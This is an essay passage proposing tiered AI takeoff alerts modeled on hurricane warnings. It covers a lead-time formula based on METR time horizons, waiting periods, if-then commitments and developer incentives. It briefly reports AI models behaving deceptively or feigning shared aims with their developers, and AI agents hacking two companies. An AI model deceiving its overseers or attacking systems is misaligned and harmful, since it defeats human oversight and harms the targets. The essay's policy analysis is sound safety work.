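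*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a possible US law. Its most novel element is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a much stronger new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed a training run.

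### How long the responses take

Responding to a takeoff alert takes time, just as an evacuation does. Testing is among the quickest responses, but METR needs at least a week or two to measure one model's time horizon, so Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves room for about one such test. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, or 77 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models took 16 weeks, which is too long for either.

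Governments usually take longer, though they can be quick in an emergency.

| Response | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency rule | US vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers, 2021 | 8 weeks from announcement to publication |
| Voluntary agreement | White House accord, 2026 | 9 weeks after the employees' letter |
| Outside assessment | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks |
| National law after a shock | US education act after Sputnik, 1958 | 11 months |
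| National or regional law in normal times | European Union's AI Act, 2021 to 2024 | 39 months from proposal to entry into force |
| International agreement | Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | 28 months from the report of the ozone hole to signing |

The faster entries make the government responses look a little better than they were. The Supreme Court blocked the vaccination rule ten weeks after it came out. The White House accord was voluntary and not a direct response to the letter. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Congress mostly handed out money, which is easier than restricting an industry. Even the ozone treaty had a head start, because governments had signed a framework agreement two months before scientists reported the hole. The treaty also took another 15 months to come into force after it was signed.

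Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. US states may move sooner than Congress. Amodei would let them go further than a federal law in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This would resemble the way local officials can act on a hurricane forecast before the national alert.

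### Counting back from the danger level

Let H be the level of an indicator at which the danger begins, D the number of months the indicator takes to double, and R the action time in months. The indicator doubles R/D times during the response, so the alert has to go out when it reaches

A = H / 2^(R/D)

Suppose the indicator is the time horizon and the danger level is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. This level is only illustrative, because nobody has shown that a takeoff begins at any particular time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time, D, at 3.6 months. A three-month response then needs an alert at 1/1.8 of the danger level, and a 12-month response needs one at 1/10. The table gives these alert levels in hours, along with the levels for the older doubling time of seven months and for a doubling time that falls steadily from 3.6 months to 1.8 in the year after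 the alert.

| Action time | D = 3.6 months | D = 7 months | D falling from 3.6 to 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94 hours | 124 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 months | 17 hours | 51 hours | 7 hours |

Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an alert that leaves 12 months to respond should have gone out about two and a half months ago. At the older pace, it would not be due until about June 2027. Mowshowitz sees similar urgency in METR's assessment of Anthropic, which, naively extrapolated, puts AI less than a year from building its own successors without human help.

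The last column shows why long responses are risky. If progress speeds up after the alert, the three-month response needs to start only slightly earlier, at 90 hours instead of 94, but the 12-month response needs to start at 7 hours instead of 17. A wrong guess about D causes a similar problem. Officials who assumed a doubling time of seven months would start the 12-month response at 51 hours, and if the true doubling time were 3.6 months, they would have only about six months to complete it.

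People with very different ideas of how capable a dangerous model would be can still agree on roughly when to prepare, because halving the danger level brings the date forward by one doubling time. Someone who thinks the danger begins at 84 hours has about six months left, compared with nine and a half for someone who thinks it begins at 167. Even a tenfold disagreement moves the date by only a year.

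To be ready by September 2027, a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act would have needed a formal proposal in June 2024, and a treaty on the ozone treaty's schedule would have needed negotiations to start in May 2025. Responses this slow are more like strengthening roofs than evacuating, because governments have to begin them before anyone can forecast the particular storm.

Lead time also has to be counted back from the right level of danger. Hurricane forecasters count back from the first dangerous winds rather than the worst ones. For a takeoff, the equivalent is the point when responding becomes hard, for example because models improve faster than outsiders can test them. For reviews that take 16 weeks, that point may be close.

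An alerting body would also need frequent readings, because at the current pace horizons grow by 21% in a month and 78% in a quarter. With quarterly reports, the indicator could be well below 94 hours in one report and far above it in the next.

### What a waiting period would buy

A waiting period gives people more time for other responses if it slows progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a model of how AI research might speed up. Lifland (2026) uses it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

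In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

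These estimates all rely on the same model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But the reasoning is persuasive, and it applies even more strongly to Anthropic's delayed training run. Lifland puts the delay at six weeks and estimates that it set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

In the example above, a two-month delay would leave eleven and a half months before the danger level instead of nine and a half. A 12-month response would still finish about two weeks late. Lifland also assumed that the waits would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. A law could hardly take effect that soon, so developers would first have to agree to the waits themselves.

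The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the proposal is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. If dangerous AI is six model generations away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, which is enough time for one assessment like METR's but not for a new law.

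### An advisory, a watch and a warning

A hurricane watch is useful in addition to a warning because easy preparations, made early, let people wait for a better forecast. The same reasoning supports having at least two levels of takeoff alert. The scheme in this table adds an earlier advisory. Its probabilities come from hurricane practice, and a real alerting body would have to set its own.

| | Advisory | Watch | Warning |
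|---|---|---|---|
| When to issue it | AI poses a growing threat, whether or not a takeoff is likely | At least a 10% chance of reaching the danger level within 12 months | At least a 30% chance of reaching it within 3 months |
| Governments | Publish forecasts every month | Draft emergency rules, hire testers, decide who can order a halt | Impose or lengthen waiting periods, block unsafe training and internal use |
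| Developers | Report serious incidents and internal test results | Admit outside evaluators, tighten security, rehearse a pause | Keep the newest models out of AI research until outsiders have tested them |
| Operators of important software | Follow the forecasts | Fix known flaws, test backups | Cut AI agents' access to critical systems |

Every step taken under the watch is reversible, and most would be useful even if no takeoff came. A draft rule need not be issued. Better security for AI models helps against theft as well as against a takeoff. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two countries could test it during a watch. Each level includes actions for people outside the AI companies, which Anthropic's November filing did not.

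Under the hurricane procedure, a watch would be in effect today if forecasters trusted the current trend, because that trend reaches 167 hours in less than ten months. A warning would not be due yet, because time horizons would have to grow more than sixfold in three months, and at the current pace they will not quite double. Forecasters who doubt that a 167-hour horizon would lead to a takeoff could reasonably choose another danger level, but they would have to specify it.

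The advisory, like those for potential tropical cyclones, can be issued whether or not the larger event follows. OpenAI's agents hacked two companies in July without any takeoff. An alerting body that had to wait for experts to agree that a takeoff had begun couldn't issue alerts about such cases. It might also be better to name an alert after the danger, such as AI-run cyberattacks, than after a takeoff, whose definition people dispute.

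The body issuing the alerts would need the power to skip a level, because a new training method could advance AI between two monthly readings as suddenly as Hurricane Otis strengthened.

People disagree most about what a warning should trigger. Amodei says that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. He doubts that one or two more years would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. They therefore disagree partly about action time. If safety research needs many years, the formula implies that the alert should have come long ago, and a warning that gives three months is of little use.

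### Fixing the triggers in advance

Developers and governments could agree on the response before they know when they will have to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky describes how in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if an AI model has a certain ability, it will have certain protections in place or delay the model.

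Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach an untrained attacker through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer's commitment would apply if the model gave an attacker with, say, $50,000 and six months a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevented this help, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. People who think this ability is imminent can support the commitment because they expect it to bring these protections soon, and people who think it is decades away can support it because they expect it to require little more than the tests.

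Karnofsky suggests a buffer, in which developers act when tests show that a dangerous ability is near instead of waiting until it is clearly present. Developers could use the lead-time formula to choose the buffer's size. If the protections take three months and the ability doubles every 3.6 months, developers should start work on them when the ability reaches 56% of the danger level. Many dangerous abilities can't be measured as a percentage, though, so in practice developers would have to choose an easier test that a model should pass about three months before it reaches the danger level.

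People can also abandon a commitment when its trigger is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what someone might have written in 2020 and gives the example of a pause if AI models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and companies have carried on. They may have been right to, since a trigger written in 2020 might have been a poor one, but this suggests that people find reasons to reinterpret a trigger once acting on it becomes difficult. The National Hurricane Center changes its criteria between seasons and announces the changes beforehand. An AI alerting body could likewise revise its thresholds only on fixed dates, and never while a reading was close to a threshold.

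### When to lift an alert

A hurricane moves on, but AI models do not become less capable, so an alert based only on the time horizon would never end. Forecasters should instead lift a takeoff alert when models are no longer likely to reach the danger level within the action time. If horizons were still at 27 hours but took a year to double, they would need more than two and a half years to reach 167 hours, so the 12-month watch could end.

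As with hurricanes, the threshold for lifting an alert should be well below the one for issuing it. Suppose an alert begins when the best estimate of a company's speed-up reaches 2 and ends only when the whole 95% interval lies below 2. With an interval as wide as METR's for Anthropic, the best estimate would have to fall to about 1.4 before the alert ended. A drop from 2 to 1.9 would be well within the margin of error, so it would not justify lifting the alert.

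Three further rules would help:

- A warning steps down to a watch first, and only after two readings in a row support it.
- Expensive orders, such as a block on training, expire after 90 days unless the agency renews them and publishes its reasons.
- An order to delay a model can also end because the protections are ready, even if progress is still fast.

The expiry rule differs from hurricane practice because a hurricane warning lasts only a few days, while a takeoff warning could last for years and give a government a standing excuse to control an industry. The most intrusive orders under the alert can expire while the alert stays in force.

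### The fire alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that people would wait in vain for an agreed signal. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted.

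Yudkowsky concludes that people stay when they see smoke because they fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that no event in AI research would do this, because experts could always dispute what it meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion, many people mainly learned that chess was easier than they had thought.

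Grace (2021) disagrees about how alarms work. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another video, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger more gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first.

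The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better in one respect. Yudkowsky expected heads of major AI research groups to keep dismissing the danger until the end, but some of them signed the July letter. But they still disagree about what to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect no takeoff. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* gave only a 15% chance that experts would agree so clearly by the late 2020s that no major news organization would deny the near-term risk.

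Hurricane warnings suggest a way around the problem. A town under a warning will probably not get hurricane-force winds, yet schools close and families leave, even though the sky may be clear and there is no undeniable sign of danger. The warning works because an agency has defined its terms in advance and because officials follow it with instructions, which the people in Grace's video were waiting for. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against waiting for an alarm to arise on its own, but weaker against building one. He also complained that people who wanted to start later had no "worked table of timed responses", which coastal emergency managers do have.

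The table should be in place before something frightening happens. The If Anyone Builds It page *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says it is hard to tell whether more alarming events will come, but that the world is not ready to make good use of them. July's breach seems to support this. It led one company to pause its training for a time, but no government had a response prepared.

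### No past takeoffs to learn from

An alerting body can't calibrate its forecasts because it has no past takeoffs to check them against, and some experts have badly misjudged how close other inventions were. Yudkowsky recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away. They flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. These cases are memorable, not a fair sample, and they don't show how often experts predict inventions too early. But they do suggest that an alerting body shouldn't wait for leading researchers to feel confident that a takeoff is near.

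Forecasters can at least test the parts of a takeoff forecast that can be checked soon. If horizons double every 3.6 months from late November, the best public models should reach about 54 hours in early March 2027. A monitor could publish dozens of such predictions each year, with probabilities, and count how many come true. Hurricane forecasters issued warnings for years before they published any probabilities, so an alert system can start without good calibration. But they saw new storms every season and could learn from their mistakes. Good forecasts of benchmark scores would still leave open whether those scores lead to a takeoff.

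### Companies that own the instruments

The National Hurricane Center has nothing to gain from a storm, but AI developers, who hold the best evidence of a takeoff, could lose a great deal from an alert.

OceanGate, whose submersible imploded in 2023, is a bad precedent for acting on warnings. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* recounts that the company fired an employee who refused to approve crewed tests without a scan of the hull for flaws. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and no rule required anyone to stop.

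Anthropic has behaved better than that by letting METR in, despite redacting some material. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on what was redacted. That right is a sensible minimum for any outside evaluator, because it lets readers see how much they are taking on trust. Amodei's proposed law would go further and require every leading developer to give resident evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

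Without such access, an alerting body would have to allow for models it cannot see. Suppose the strongest internal models are three months ahead of the public ones. If the public models have a horizon of 27 hours, the internal ones then have a horizon of about 48, and the body would have to issue the alert for a three-month response when public models reach 53 hours instead of 94. At the current pace, they would reach 53 hours in March 2027. The three-month gap is a guess, so there is good reason to ask developers to report the actual gap.

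### Alerts that change the event

A takeoff alert could speed up AI research, whereas a hurricane warning does not change the hurricane's path. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States responded by racing. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. After a takeoff alert, every government would hear that a decisive technology was close, and every developer would have a reason to finish its next model before restrictions arrived.

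Under the formula, if the alert made developers race and the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 3, a 12-month response would have to start at 10 hours instead of 17. If the alert persuaded them to slow down and the doubling time rose to 5 months, the same response could start at 32 hours. Public models have not reached 32 hours yet, so a response that is too late under the current trend would then be on time. Slowing progress early may therefore be the most valuable thing a watch could achieve.

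Whether developers would slow down depends on what they expect one another to do. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down but fears being the only one to do so. Karnofsky accepts that early voluntary commitments may need an escape clause, releasing a company if a rival outside the agreement were close to building something more capable. The clause makes it easier to sign up, but it is most likely to apply during a takeoff, when the commitment matters most. Rules binding every developer in a country would remove the need for the clause there. Binding developers in different countries takes an international agreement, the kind with the longest action time, which is why the signers of the July letter wanted work on it to begin before anyone needed it.

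A false alarm about takeoff could also do more harm than a false hurricane alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. In terms of the cost-loss rule, they think protection does a lot of harm and prevents little. They may be right about a long pause or a permanent licensing system. The objection is much weaker against hiring testers and drafting rules, so it supports a high threshold for a warning and a low one for a watch.

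A successful alert would be hard to tell from a false one. If developers slowed down and no takeoff followed, critics would say there had never been any danger. Hurricane warnings are easier to check, because everyone can see where the storm went even when it misses. An AI alerting body would need to publish with each alert what it expected the indicators to do if nobody acted, and which readings over the next few months would show that it had been wrong.
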